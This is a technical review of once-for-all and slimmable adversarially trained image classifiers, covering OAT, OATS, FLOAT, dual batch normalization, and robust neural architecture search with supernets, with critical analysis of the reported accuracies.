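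Interference also depends on which sub-networks train together, so a sub-network's accuracy inside a supernet depends partly on the others that share its weights. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes an experiment that randomly divided 64 small architectures into groups that shared weights. Some architectures helped each other and others did harm, even in groups of two, and the architecture that was best when trained alone came last in its group.

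Researchers still don't agree on the best order of training. *GrowTAS* (2025) reverses progressive shrinking for vision transformers, training small sub-networks first and then building larger ones on them. *SOLAR* (2025) still lists conflicting gradients among the main difficulties of once-for-all training.

Adversarial training may well make interference worse. Xu and colleagues found that gradients on a shared layer agreed more when they trained the sub-networks to have similar inputs and outputs at that layer, but attacking each width separately makes the inputs differ from the first layer onward. None of these experiments measured that effect, and naive sharing may reduce accuracy under attack by more than the three to four points seen on clean images.

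## 2020–2023: Adversarial training at every width

*Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about a method, OAT, that lets users trade clean accuracy against robustness after a network is trained. The paper also extends OAT to slimmable networks, training one against attacks at each of its three widths. The results show that a robust slimmable network with three widths is feasible, but they don't show how much robustness it loses by sharing weights.

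### Robustness as a setting

Adversarial training often mixes a clean loss and an adversarial loss:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(f(x),y) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

Here λ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 gives ordinary training, and a value of 1 gives the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. λ is similar to the robustness weight in TRADES, but on a different scale. Developers normally fix λ before training, so trying six values means training six networks.

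During training, OAT draws a value of λ for each image in a batch from the set 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. It uses this value to weight the image's clean and adversarial losses, and also feeds it into the network as an extra input. An input of 0.1 therefore always goes with a mostly clean loss, and an input of 1 with an entirely adversarial one. After training, the user can adjust the network's behaviour by changing the input, without changing the weights.

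To pass λ in, OAT converts each value into a random vector of 128 numbers, nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the other values. Two small networks, g₁ and g₂, read the vector and produce a scale and a shift for every channel:

$$\mathrm{FiLM}(h_c) = \gamma_c h_c + \beta_c, \qquad \gamma = g_1(\lambda), \quad \beta = g_2(\lambda)$$

where h_c is the output of channel c. This is feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), and OAT has such a layer after every batch normalization layer. The input λ can strengthen, weaken or shift a channel, but it can't change the convolution weights. The encoding matters a little: on CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy was 93.68% with the 128-number vectors and 92.53% when Wang, Chen and colleagues fed in λ as a plain number.

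### Separate normalization for clean and attacked images

The first version of OAT used ordinary batch normalization and failed. On SVHN, a dataset of digits photographed from house numbers, robust accuracy stayed between 61.81% and 62.62% as λ moved from 1 down to 0.1, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. The network had fitted the attacked images, and changing λ mostly had little effect on its predictions.

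To find the cause, they trained separate ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a fixed λ, and compared the running means and variances in the last normalization layer. The statistics for the nonzero values of λ largely overlapped, but those for λ = 0 were distinct, even from those for λ = 0.1. A single set of running averages would therefore have to represent two different distributions, the problem that switchable batch normalization solves for different widths.

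The remedy, dual batch normalization, came from earlier work on ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced an auxiliary normalization layer for attacked images to raise clean accuracy rather than robustness. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) applied the same idea to robustness. Xie and Yuille attacked a ResNet-152 with 2,000 steps of PGD, targeting a random wrong class each time, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images gave 20.9% robust accuracy. Removing the clean images raised it to 39.2%.

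Xie and Yuille suggested that clean and attacked images come from two different "domains", so normalization statistics estimated from a mixture suit neither. They gave each kind of image its own normalization layers and shared the convolution weights. The network reached 38.3% robust accuracy with the layers for attacked images, almost as high as when trained only on attacked images. Switching to the layers for clean images gave 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary network. No single setting gives both figures, because the network uses one set of normalization layers at a time.

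OAT instead sends every image with λ = 0 through one normalization layer and every image with a nonzero λ through the other. At λ = 0.3, for example, both the clean and attacked versions of an image go through the second layer. The user's choice of λ also determines the layer at test time, so the network doesn't need to detect attacks.

With dual normalization, a single OAT network on SVHN ranged from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust. OAT's results on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (a dataset with fewer but larger images) were close to those of dedicated full-size networks trained at each λ, and sometimes better. Robust accuracy was measured against PGD-7 with the usual limit of 8/255.

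In a further experiment in the appendix, Wang, Chen and colleagues left λ = 0 out of training and used ordinary normalization instead of dual normalization. On CIFAR-10, OAT then came within half a point of the dedicated networks at every nonzero λ, but its best clean accuracy was 91.5%, against 93.1% with dual normalization. A developer who never needs the purely clean setting could probably do without the second normalization layer.

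### OATS, step by step

The extension to several widths is called OATS, for once-for-all adversarial training and slimming. It takes two settings from the user, λ and the width factor, which can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A training step follows the slimmable procedure, with a new attack at each width:

1. The training program takes a batch of images, draws a λ for each one, and clears the old gradients.
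2. It selects the half-width sub-network, along with the normalization layers for that width.
3. It runs PGD against this sub-network to produce attacked images.
4. It runs the clean and attacked images through the same sub-network, weights the two losses by λ, and stores the gradient.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 at the other two widths, computing new attacked images each time and adding the gradients to the stored total.
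6. It updates the shared weights once.

Each width therefore trains on the images that are hardest for it, not on images transferred from the full network.

OATS replaces each normalization layer in the original network with six, two for each of the three widths. One of the two is for λ = 0 and the other is for nonzero λ. The half-width sub-network at λ = 0.2, for example, uses the half-width layer for nonzero λ. The modulation layers add little computation, since one image takes 1.18 billion operations in OATS and 1.16 billion in the same slimmable network without them.

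With PGD-7, one OATS training step takes about sixteen times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Each width needs about nine forward and backward passes per step, seven for the attack and two for the losses. The computation in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of its width, so the three widths together take 1 + 0.56 + 0.25 = 1.81 times as much computation as the full width alone. But one OATS run replaces the eighteen separate adversarial training runs that dedicated networks would need to cover six values of λ at three widths.

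### What the comparison with PGD-ATS measures

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared OATS with a baseline they devised, PGD adversarial training and slimming (PGD-ATS), which is a slimmable network trained with the mixed loss at one fixed λ. The user can change its width but not its robustness setting, so the researchers trained a separate PGD-ATS network for each λ.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested OATS and PGD-ATS with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-7 and plotted clean against robust accuracy at three widths. The two methods' curves were very close at every width. At width 0.75, the most robust OATS setting beat the most robust PGD-ATS network by 0.67 points of clean accuracy and 1.34 points of robust accuracy. The robust gain is larger than the run-to-run variation of up to 0.8 points that Wu and colleagues found in their width study, but it is one favourable example from a set of curves,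 and Wang, Chen and colleagues give no repeated runs for it. OATS without dual normalization did so badly that its curve fell outside the range of the main plot.

PGD-ATS also shares weights between widths, so the comparison changes only whether the network has to handle several values of λ. It shows that adding the λ setting to a robust slimmable network reduces performance little, if at all.

The abstract says that OAT and OATS perform as well as "dedicatedly trained models at various configurations". This is accurate for OAT, because the baseline is a full-size network trained alone. For OATS, the baseline is trained for one λ but multiple widths. The appendix replots the OATS and PGD-ATS results as functions of λ but includes no narrow network trained alone. The study therefore doesn't measure how much robustness a sub-network loses by sharing weights.

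### The missing quarter-width sub-network

The original slimmable networks also had a width factor of 0.25, which Wang, Chen and colleagues dropped. They say in a footnote that its clean accuracy was reasonable but its robust accuracy was too low to be meaningful. They attribute this to the sub-network's small capacity but give no figures.

Small capacity may be part of the cause, since Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks can fail completely under adversarial training, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues' narrowest WideResNet-34, with widening factor 1, reached 47.81% robust accuracy under PGD-20 when trained alone with TRADES. Its three stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels, similar to the 16, 32, 64 and 128 in the four stages of a quarter-width ResNet-34. The two networks differ in design and training method, so this doesn't prove that weight sharing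 was the cause, but it does show that a network of about this width can be fairly robust.

Training a quarter-width ResNet-34 alone with the same loss would have shown whether interference from the wider sub-networks caused the very low robust accuracy at that width. If the separately trained network also did badly, the cause would be capacity or the training method. The low accuracy matters because the weakest devices need small width factors. On clean images, Yu and colleagues' slimmable MobileNet v1 did better at width 0.25 than the published dedicated network, so clean results are a poor guide to robustness at this width.

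### FLOAT: noise on the weights in place of modulation layers

In *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022) wanted to remove OAT's modulation layers. By their count, modulating a layer with C channels adds about 4C² weights, compared with 9C² in a 3×3 convolution with C inputs and C outputs. Modulation adds little computation because it runs once per image rather than at every position, but the extra weights take up memory. At eight bits per weight, a ResNet-34 needs 31.4 megabytes with OAT and 21.28 without the modulation layers.

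They also found that OAT was sensitive to the values of λ used in training. On CIFAR-10, changing these values changed clean accuracy by up to 11 points and robust accuracy by up to 22. Wang, Chen and colleagues had found almost no difference when they tried a second set of values on SVHN, but that set only added 0.6 and 0.8 to the first.

Kundu and colleagues' replacement is fast learnable once-for-all adversarial training, or FLOAT. It adds random noise to the weights of each layer l:

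$$\hat{\theta}^{\,l} = \theta^{\,l} + \lambda\,\alpha^{l}\,\eta^{l}, \qquad \eta^{l} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, (\sigma^{l})^2)$$

Here θ is the layer's ordinary weights, and η is noise with the same standard deviation as those weights. Each layer has one scaling factor α, which starts at 0.25 and is trained along with the weights. During training, λ is either 0 or 1. FLOAT splits each batch in half, runs the clean half with the ordinary weights, and attacks the other half with PGD-7 before running it with the noisy weights. Each half has its own normalization layer, so FLOAT still depends on dual batch normalization.

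At test time the user can choose intermediate settings by scaling the noise down. A threshold determines which normalization layer the network uses. If the threshold is 0, any noise selects the layer for attacked images. If it is 0.5, settings up to 0.5 use the layer for clean images with increasing noise, and higher settings use the layer for attacked images, with the noise starting again from nearly zero. At a setting of 0.2, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 increased clean accuracy by an average of 4.8 points over five datasets and lowered robust accuracy by 15.9 points. Most of the change in robustness therefore comes from switching normalization layers, and the adjustment isn't very smooth.

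FLOAT trained up to 1.43 times as fast as OAT, partly because it needs only two values of λ. Kundu and colleagues also made several smaller versions:

- FLOATS-i removes individual weights during training, which saves memory but leaves all the channels in place.
- FLOATS-c removes whole channels, which also saves computation, and produces one network of one size.
- FLOAT slim is a slimmable network with width factors 0.5 and 1.
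- FLOATS slim is a slimmable network that also removes individual weights, keeping 30% of them overall.

The table gives their results for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-7. The clean setting is λ = 0 and the robust setting is λ = 1.

| Version | Clean setting: clean / robust accuracy (%) | Robust setting: clean / robust accuracy (%) | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOAT, full width | 94.83 / 22.52 | 89.1 / 56.71 | 1× |
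| FLOATS-i, full width | 94.12 / 18.7 | 88.6 / 55.92 | 10× |
| FLOATS-c, fewer channels | 93.84 / 17.2 | 86.87 / 53.2 | 2.94× |
| FLOATS slim, width 0.5 | 94.26 / 19.1 | 88.9 / 55.44 | 4.76× |

In the robust setting, the pruned half-width sub-network scores 0.2 points lower in clean accuracy and 1.27 points lower in robust accuracy than an unpruned full-width network that Kundu and colleagues trained separately. This is a small loss for a user choosing a network for a phone, but it combines the effects of lower width, pruning and weight sharing, which could partly cancel. Halving the width may make little difference anyway, since separate networks with widening factors 5 and 10 differed by less than a point in Wu and colleagues' TRADES runs.

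This half-width sub-network was probably pruned lightly. Before pruning, it would have about a quarter of the full network's weights, and a 4.76-fold reduction leaves 21%. If the storage figure describes the sub-network alone, it kept about 84% of its weights, while the weights used only at full width were pruned to about 12%. That split would make sense because both widths depend on the sub-network's weights.

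FLOATS-c is the closest thing in the table to a dedicated small network, since it has fewer channels and doesn't share weights with any other width. The slimmable sub-network is 2.24 points more robust than FLOATS-c and uses less memory. This is mildly encouraging for weight sharing, but FLOATS-c removes different numbers of channels from different layers, and that removal may have lowered its robustness. This table, too, lacks a half-width FLOAT network trained alone.

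Kundu and colleagues also compared FLOAT slim with a slimmable version of OAT at both widths. FLOAT slim did better at every setting they tested, by up to 3.6 points, and trained up to 1.9 times as fast. Both are weight-shared networks, as in the comparison with PGD-ATS.

### What weight noise does to a gradient attack

Random weights complicate the evaluation of FLOAT. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, but if the network draws new noise on every pass, each gradient comes from a slightly different network than the one that will classify the final image. The attack can then fail because the gradients are unreliable, even when some change to the image would cause a misclassification.

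Suppose, for example, that the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 over the noise and that individual draws have a standard deviation of 2. PGD uses only the sign, which a single draw gets right about 69% of the time. The average of 20 draws has a standard deviation of 0.45 and gets the sign right about 99% of the time. Averaging therefore gives an attacker much better directions but requires twenty times as many gradient computations.

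In a preliminary experiment, Kundu and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 with noisy weights and ordinary adversarial training, then reduced the noise at test time without changing anything else. Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. The fall could mean that the noise had been disrupting the attack, or that the network had adapted to the noise in training and worked less well without it. PGD results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

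Kundu and colleagues tested FLOAT with the "random" variant of AutoAttack, which suits networks of this kind because it averages gradients over repeated draws. FLOAT was more robust than networks with plain adversarial training at every setting, with similar or better clean accuracy. This is the best evidence that its robustness is real, but it covers only the full-width ResNet-34. They report no such test for the half-width sub-network, whose 55.44% comes from PGD-7. The random variant also omits Square Attack, which would have been a useful extra check because it uses no gradients.

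In the published version, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, in *FLOAT* (2023), added a standard checklist for "obfuscated gradients", meaning defences that work by misleading gradient attacks. They report the following:

- A single-step attack was weaker than PGD, as it should be when the gradients are useful.
- Images computed against another network were also weaker, by about 13 points, than images computed against the network itself.
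- Accuracy fell to about zero as they raised the limit on pixel changes.
- Accuracy levelled off as they increased the number of PGD steps.

These results count against severe masking, in which gradients would be nearly useless. They don't rule out a moderate effect of a few points, since PGD could still beat weaker attacks while falling short of an attack that averages over the noise. The gap between the half-width sub-network and the full network is only 1.27 points, so even a modest difference in how noise affects the attack at each width could change it noticeably. The remaining item on the checklist is whether random sampling can find adversarial examples. Kundu and colleagues mark it as passed because gradient attacks can fool the network, but they don't describe a random search.

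### Objections to dual batch normalization

OAT, OATS and FLOAT all rely on dual batch normalization, and researchers have disputed both its practical value and the explanation for why it works.

The practical objection to dual normalization is that nobody knows in advance which images an attacker has altered. Xie and Yuille acknowledged this and therefore reported results for the two sets of layers separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raised the same objection in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, although two of them had also worked on OAT. They blended the two sets of layers in different proportions in a ResNet-26 trained on ImageNet. With only the clean layers, the network had 69.71% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under the adaptive version of PGD with cross-entropy. Giving the layers for attacked images 90% of the weight raised robust accuracy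 to 6.27% but lowered clean accuracy to 57.08%.

Their alternative was a network without batch normalization, which keeps its signals stable by standardizing the weights. It reached 70.13% clean and 6.34% robust accuracy in a single setting. Dual normalization therefore isn't the only way to train on both kinds of image, and at nearly equal robust accuracy, its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. All these networks have low robustness in absolute terms. The one without batch normalization scored 5.04% in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' test with the two adaptive PGD attacks from AutoAttack. They didn't try several widths, but a supernet built this way might need no normalization layers instead of six.

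Supporters of OAT can reply that λ is set for a whole situation, so the network doesn't need to classify each image as clean or attacked. Wang, Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that becomes more cautious in an unfamiliar or hostile environment. This works if danger is visible in advance. An attacker who can choose when to attack would do so while the car is in its most accurate and least robust setting.

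Another approach is to use the two sets of layers only during training. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) describes a network that learns from clean images through one set and from attacked images through the other, then classifies every image with the set for attacked images. This removes the need to choose between the sets at test time, but also the adjustable setting that was the purpose of OAT.

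Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to this explanation in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. Dual normalization duplicates both the running statistics and the learned scale and shift. Zhang and colleagues duplicated each part separately in a ResNet-18 trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, with attacks kept within the usual limit of 8/255.

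| Normalization during training | Layer used in the test | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | Shared | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 |
| Everything separate | For attacked images | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 |
| Everything separate | For clean images | 94.91 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Separate scale and shift only | For attacked images | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 |
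| Separate statistics only | For attacked images | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 |

At this limit, separating either the statistics or the scale and shift recovers most of the benefit of dual normalization. At 16/255, separating the scale and shift gave 23.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as full dual normalization, while separating the statistics gave only 10.64%. The scale and shift therefore matter more, contrary to Xie and Yuille's explanation.

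Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the original evidence for two domains. Xie and Yuille had plotted the statistics of the two layers and found them far apart, but each layer had its own scale and shift, which affect the statistics of later layers. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics with the same scale and shift, those for clean and attacked images almost coincided. In a network trained only on clean images, random noise of 16/255 moved the statistics about as far as an attack of the same size. The noise reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack reduced it to zero, so a shift in the statistics doesn't explain the loss of accuracy under attack.

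They propose that the conflict is between two tasks, accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack, and that a network needs some separate parameters for each. A shared network with single normalization and two final classification layers behaved much like one with dual normalization, but was less robust. They also cite earlier work by Rebuffi and colleagues, who matched dual normalization by adding small modules for each kind of input.

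This account fits OATS only partly. Yu and colleagues found that for different widths, separate statistics matter more than a separate scale and shift. For clean and attacked images, the scale and shift matter more, so the six layers in OATS would then be solving two different problems. But OAT's modulation layers already provide a scale and shift for each λ, so on this account OAT should have worked without dual normalization, and it didn't. Learning the scale and shift through small networks that take λ as input may be harder than learning them directly, but neither group tested this.

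In one of their experiments, keeping the batch-normalization scale and shift for attacked images but recomputing the statistics on clean images gave 46.55% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 46.19% with the original statistics. Yu and Huang already recompute the statistics of their universally slimmable networks after training. If the result carries over to narrow sub-networks, a developer could recompute the statistics for each width on clean images without running PGD, which could reduce the computation needed for larger robust supernets.

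The AutoAttack results cast doubt on the evaluation of OATS. The network with fully shared normalization looks about as robust as the others under PGD-10, at 49.75%, but its accuracy falls to 7.03% under AutoAttack. That is a 43-point gap, compared with the gaps of 2.7 to 4.0 points that Dong and colleagues found for distilled networks. Wang, Chen and colleagues report only PGD-7 results for OATS. They tested three other attacks, the strongest of them PGD-20, but only on the full-width OAT network on SVHN. PGD-ATS trains one normalization layer per width on both clean and attacked images whenever λ is between 0 and 1, so its PGD-7 results at those settings may be far too high. At λ = 1 it trains only on attacked images and should not have this problem. OATS is harder to judge because its layer for nonzero λ also handles clean images during training. Testing with AutoAttack could therefore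 increase or reduce the 1.34-point advantage at width 0.75.

Adding a penalty during training may be a simpler remedy than duplicating layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues kept a single normalization layer and penalized the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of each image, much as TRADES does. At 16/255, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly above the 22.51% of dual normalization. Clean accuracy was seven points higher than dual normalization achieved with its layer for attacked images. A slimmable network trained this way might need only one normalization layer for each width, but they tested the penalty only on a full-width ResNet-18.

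## 2020–2023: Supernets used to search for robust architectures

OATS and FLOAT slim were meant to be deployed with their shared weights. Between 2020 and 2023, other groups adversarially trained supernets to find a robust architecture without training thousands of candidates separately. They usually discarded the shared weights and retrained the chosen architecture, so most of their headline accuracies don't measure how well inherited weights perform. Some of their intermediate measurements do compare inherited weights with retrained ones.

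### One-shot search under attack

This kind of search is called one-shot because a single training run serves every candidate. It usually goes as follows:

1. The researchers build a supernet that contains all the candidate architectures.
2. For each batch of images, the training program picks a random sub-network, runs PGD against it, and updates the weights it uses.
3. After training, the researchers extract many sub-networks and measure the robust accuracy of each, sometimes after brief fine-tuning.
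4. They rank the sub-networks and choose one near the top.
5. They retrain that architecture from random weights with ordinary adversarial training.

The search for a once-for-all network has similar third and fourth steps, but the developer can then keep the inherited weights. In a one-shot search, those weights only have to rank the candidates correctly. They would do so perfectly if every sub-network scored ten points below its retrained version, even though the weights themselves would perform poorly. If the drop in score instead varied randomly but never exceeded one point, the inherited weights would perform almost as well as retrained ones, but the ranking of closely matched candidates would be unreliable.

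A supernet can be used to search for robust architectures even if its own weights aren't robust. Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2023), in *XploreNAS*, searched for architectures to run on analog chips, whose electrical noise disturbs the weights. They trained the supernet's weights on clean images only. They then froze the weights, added simulated chip noise, and used attacked images to train only the parameters that choose between operations. They didn't train any weights on attacked images until they fine-tuned the chosen sub-network, so its robustness can't have come from the supernet's weights.

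### RobNet and its thousand sub-networks

In *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2020), Guo, Yang and colleagues ran a one-shot search on CIFAR-10. Their network repeats a small unit called a cell, which has two inputs and four internal nodes. Each node can take input from either cell input or any earlier node, which gives 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 possible connections. A connection can carry a 3×3 separable convolution (which needs less computation than a standard convolution), an unchanged copy of its input, both, or neither, so there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible cells.

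They trained the supernet with PGD-7, drew 1,000 architectures at random, and fine-tuned each for three epochs of adversarial training. Robust accuracy on held-out images then averaged 50.3%. They also plotted the accuracies before fine-tuning but gave no average for them, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They described it as large and considered it big enough to justify 1,000 separate fine-tuning runs.

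Guo and colleagues' explanation amounts to interference between the candidates, but batch normalization may also be involved. In *Multi-shot NAS for Discovering Adversarially Robust Convolutional Neural Architectures at Targeted Capacities*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that scores under inherited weights were meaningless until they recomputed the normalization statistics for each sub-network, which took only a few batches of images. If Guo and colleagues tested their sub-networks with the statistics left over from supernet training, some of the improvement came from correcting those statistics rather than from better weights.

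Three epochs of fine-tuning may have nearly made up for the shared training. When Guo and colleagues fully trained three architectures of the same cell-based kind, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 48.3% to 49.4%, slightly below the 50.3% average of the random sub-networks. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and perhaps different numbers of attack steps. Ning and colleagues also report that in their own search space, three epochs of fine-tuning didn't bring sub-networks to the same accuracy.

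### Which connections helped

To find out what the robust architectures had in common, Guo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the 300 most robust from the 300 least robust by their lists of connections. It classified 98.7% of them correctly, though that figure is less impressive than it looks because it was measured on its training data and the middle 400 architectures were left out. Nearly all the classifier's weights were positive, meaning that almost any extra connection made an architecture more likely to be in the robust group.

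They concluded that dense connections improve robustness. However, a denser cell also tends to have more convolutions, and so more parameters, and they found that robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of convolutions. Some of the apparent benefit of density probably comes from the network's larger size.

A more useful comparison sampled 100 architectures at each of three sizes, set by the number of convolutions. In the small and medium groups, robust accuracy was higher when a larger share of the convolutions were on direct connections between consecutive nodes rather than on connections that skip nodes. The pattern wasn't clear in the large group.

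They then let every cell have a different structure, which made the search space too large to sample well. To discard weak candidates before fine-tuning, they measured how much an attack changed the relation between each cell's input and output channels. In 50 sub-networks with inherited weights, larger changes in the deeper cells correlated with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. But a small gap doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same answer has no gap.

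The architecture they selected this way, RobNet-free, reached 52.74% accuracy under PGD-20 after full adversarial training, compared with 45.60% for ResNet-18 in the same study. This seven-point advantage depends heavily on how ResNet-18 was trained. Ning and colleagues obtained 51.9% from ResNet-18 with their own training settings, which reduces RobNet-free's advantage to under a point. They list RobNet-free at 52.7%, which matches the original figure after rounding, so they may have tested the published network rather than retraining it. Although RobNet-free has half as many parameters as ResNet-18, it needs about 40% more computation per image.

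### Why one supernet favours larger architectures

Ning and colleagues identified a bias in this kind of ranking. The candidate architectures in one of their supernets needed from 304 million to 1,344 million operations per image, and the larger ones tended to score higher partly because of their size. After a search, however, researchers often widen or narrow the top-ranked architecture to fit a budget. An architecture that ranked first because of its size can then perform worse than one that scored lower in the supernet.

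Their solution, multi-shot search, uses eight supernets with the same connections and different numbers of channels, from 12 to 64 in the first layer. It scores a candidate as follows:

1. Extract the candidate from each supernet and recompute its normalization statistics.
2. Average its clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD-7, using the inherited weights.
3. Fit a curve to the eight scores as a function of computation.
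4. Read off the estimated score at the computation budget.

The curve is

$$f(C) = \frac{a}{1 + (C/e^{b})^{c}}$$

where C is the number of operations and a, b and c are fitted separately for each candidate. When c is negative, the score rises with C and levels off at a. They chose this curve from seven by hiding one supernet at a time and predicting its ranking of 200 random architectures from the other seven. Leaving out the smallest supernet, which none of the curves predicted well, the average rank correlation was 0.921. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.)

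The bias changes which architecture scores higher. In the 24-channel supernet, the candidate chosen by its score there reached 59.4% with 329 million operations, while a candidate chosen by multi-shot search for a budget of 2,000 million operations reached 57.2%. In the 64-channel supernet, the second candidate scored higher, reaching 64.8% with 1,708 million operations, compared with 63.6% and 2,140 million for the first.

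The benefit after retraining was small. Under PGD-20, the multi-shot architectures were 0.1 points less accurate than those from an ordinary one-shot search at 1,000 million operations, but 0.3 points more accurate at 1,560 million and 0.9 points more accurate at 2,000 million. Only the last difference exceeds the variation Wu and colleagues found between repeated runs. The trend is still in the direction the theory predicts, because the supernet used for the one-shot search was well below the largest budget.

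In these experiments, inherited weights also lowered average accuracy by an estimated 7.8 points compared with retraining. A faster version of the search, which scored candidates with a single-step attack, produced an architecture for a budget of 1,560 million operations. Retrained at 1,565 million operations, it had 85.2% clean accuracy and 59.4% under the single-step attack, an average of 72.3%. Extracted from the 64-channel supernet with its inherited weights, it had an average of clean and robust accuracy of 64.5%, even though it was slightly larger, at 1,666 million operations.

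Part of this gap comes from differences other than weight sharing. The supernets trained on 40,000 images and were scored on the other 10,000, while the retrained network probably trained on all 50,000 and was scored on the test set. The training schedules also differed. Still, the gap is large, and the OATS and FLOAT studies include nothing this close to a comparison with a dedicated network.

### Weaker attacks and tiny networks

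To save computation, researchers have tried weaker attacks. Ning and colleagues found that a weaker attack worked for scoring architectures but not for training the supernet. When they trained a supernet with PGD-7, scoring 200 architectures with a single-step attack gave almost the same ranking as scoring them with PGD-7 (rank correlation 0.97). When they used the single-step attack for training too, its ranking had no useful relation to the PGD-7 ranking. They attribute this to gradient masking, the problem that Kundu and colleagues tested FLOAT for.

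Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search*, seem to have found the opposite. Their method, TAM-NAS, searches for networks of about two million parameters. Each of the supernet's 16 layers can use one of 22 block types and one of 10 widths. An evolutionary search then uses inherited weights to find sub-networks with a good balance of clean accuracy, robust accuracy and size. It keeps a sub-network only if no other is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

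They repeated the search with supernets trained under different attacks. The table lists the most robust sub-network from each search, after retraining from scratch. The second and third columns describe the attack used to train the supernet, and the last two give robust accuracy under PGD-10 at two perturbation limits.

| Dataset | Attack steps | Limit ε | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10, ε = 4/255 (%) | PGD-10, ε = 8/255 (%) |
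|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 73.18 | 52.07 | 31.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 8/255 | 76.54 | 55.11 | 31.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 8/255 | 73.19 | 51.23 | 29.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6/255 | 78.63 | 54.85 | 29.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4/255 | 75.82 | 46.87 | 20.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2/255 | 81.95 | 38.52 | 8.82 |
| SVHN | 10 | 8/255 | 87.26 | 68.17 | 50.91 |
| SVHN | 5 | 8/255 | 90.54 | 70.16 | 54.70 |
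| SVHN | 1 | 8/255 | 88.34 | 66.45 | 49.53 |
| SVHN | 10 | 6/255 | 88.45 | 69.46 | 49.87 |
| SVHN | 10 | 4/255 | 85.82 | 58.47 | 42.70 |
| SVHN | 10 | 2/255 | 91.14 | 50.66 | 21.50 |

With fewer attack steps, the final networks were about as good or better. On CIFAR-10, using two steps instead of ten raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 by 0.8 points. Xie and colleagues report a 6.4% gain in robustness, but that gain is relative and was measured under a much weaker attack, limited to 2/255.

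This is consistent with the results of Ning and colleagues, who tested how well supernets rank architectures. Each row of the TAM-NAS table is the best of several retrained networks from one search. A supernet that ranks badly can still supply one good architecture among several, and retraining hides any lack of robustness in the supernet's own weights. The table therefore suggests that one or two attack steps can be enough to train a supernet for search, but not that they are enough if the sub-networks will be deployed with their inherited weights.

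Xie and colleagues also claim that a limit beyond what the supernet can handle lowers both clean and robust accuracy in its sub-networks, but the results support only part of this. On CIFAR-10, reducing the limit from 8/255 to 6/255 raised clean accuracy by 5.5 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 2.8 points. However, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell by two points, and on both datasets the supernet trained at 8/255 gave better results at 8/255 than those trained at smaller limits.

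The perturbation limit used in retraining could explain these rows more simply. Xie and colleagues list their retraining settings but don't give this limit. If they retrained each sub-network with the same limit as its supernet, a smaller limit would tend to raise clean accuracy and lower robustness at 8/255, whatever the architecture. Architecture alone seems very unlikely to take a network of almost unchanged size from 31% to under 9%.

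The robust accuracies are also low for networks of this size. The best TAM-NAS network, with 2.15 million parameters, got 35.0% under PGD-20, while Ning and colleagues got 48.0% from a MobileNetV2 with 2.3 million parameters trained by itself. Xie and colleagues used a fast approximation of TRADES with a robustness weight of 1 instead of the usual 6, which may explain much of the difference.

### Whether inherited robustness predicts retrained robustness

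None of these studies reports a rank correlation between robust accuracy with inherited weights and after retraining. Ning and colleagues' figure of 0.921 comes from comparing one set of inherited weights with others, and their 0.97 comes from comparing two attacks on the same weights. Guo and colleagues rely on earlier work that found shared and separate training rank architectures in nearly the same order, but they don't test whether this holds under attack.

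TAM-NAS provides the most direct evidence, and it's discouraging. Xie and colleagues report that the ranking of the selected sub-networks changed greatly after retraining. In one search, the architecture that ended up best on both clean and robust accuracy hadn't stood out before retraining. However, these sub-networks had already been selected, and candidates of similar quality easily change rank, so the reordering doesn't show that inherited weights fail to separate good architectures from bad ones.

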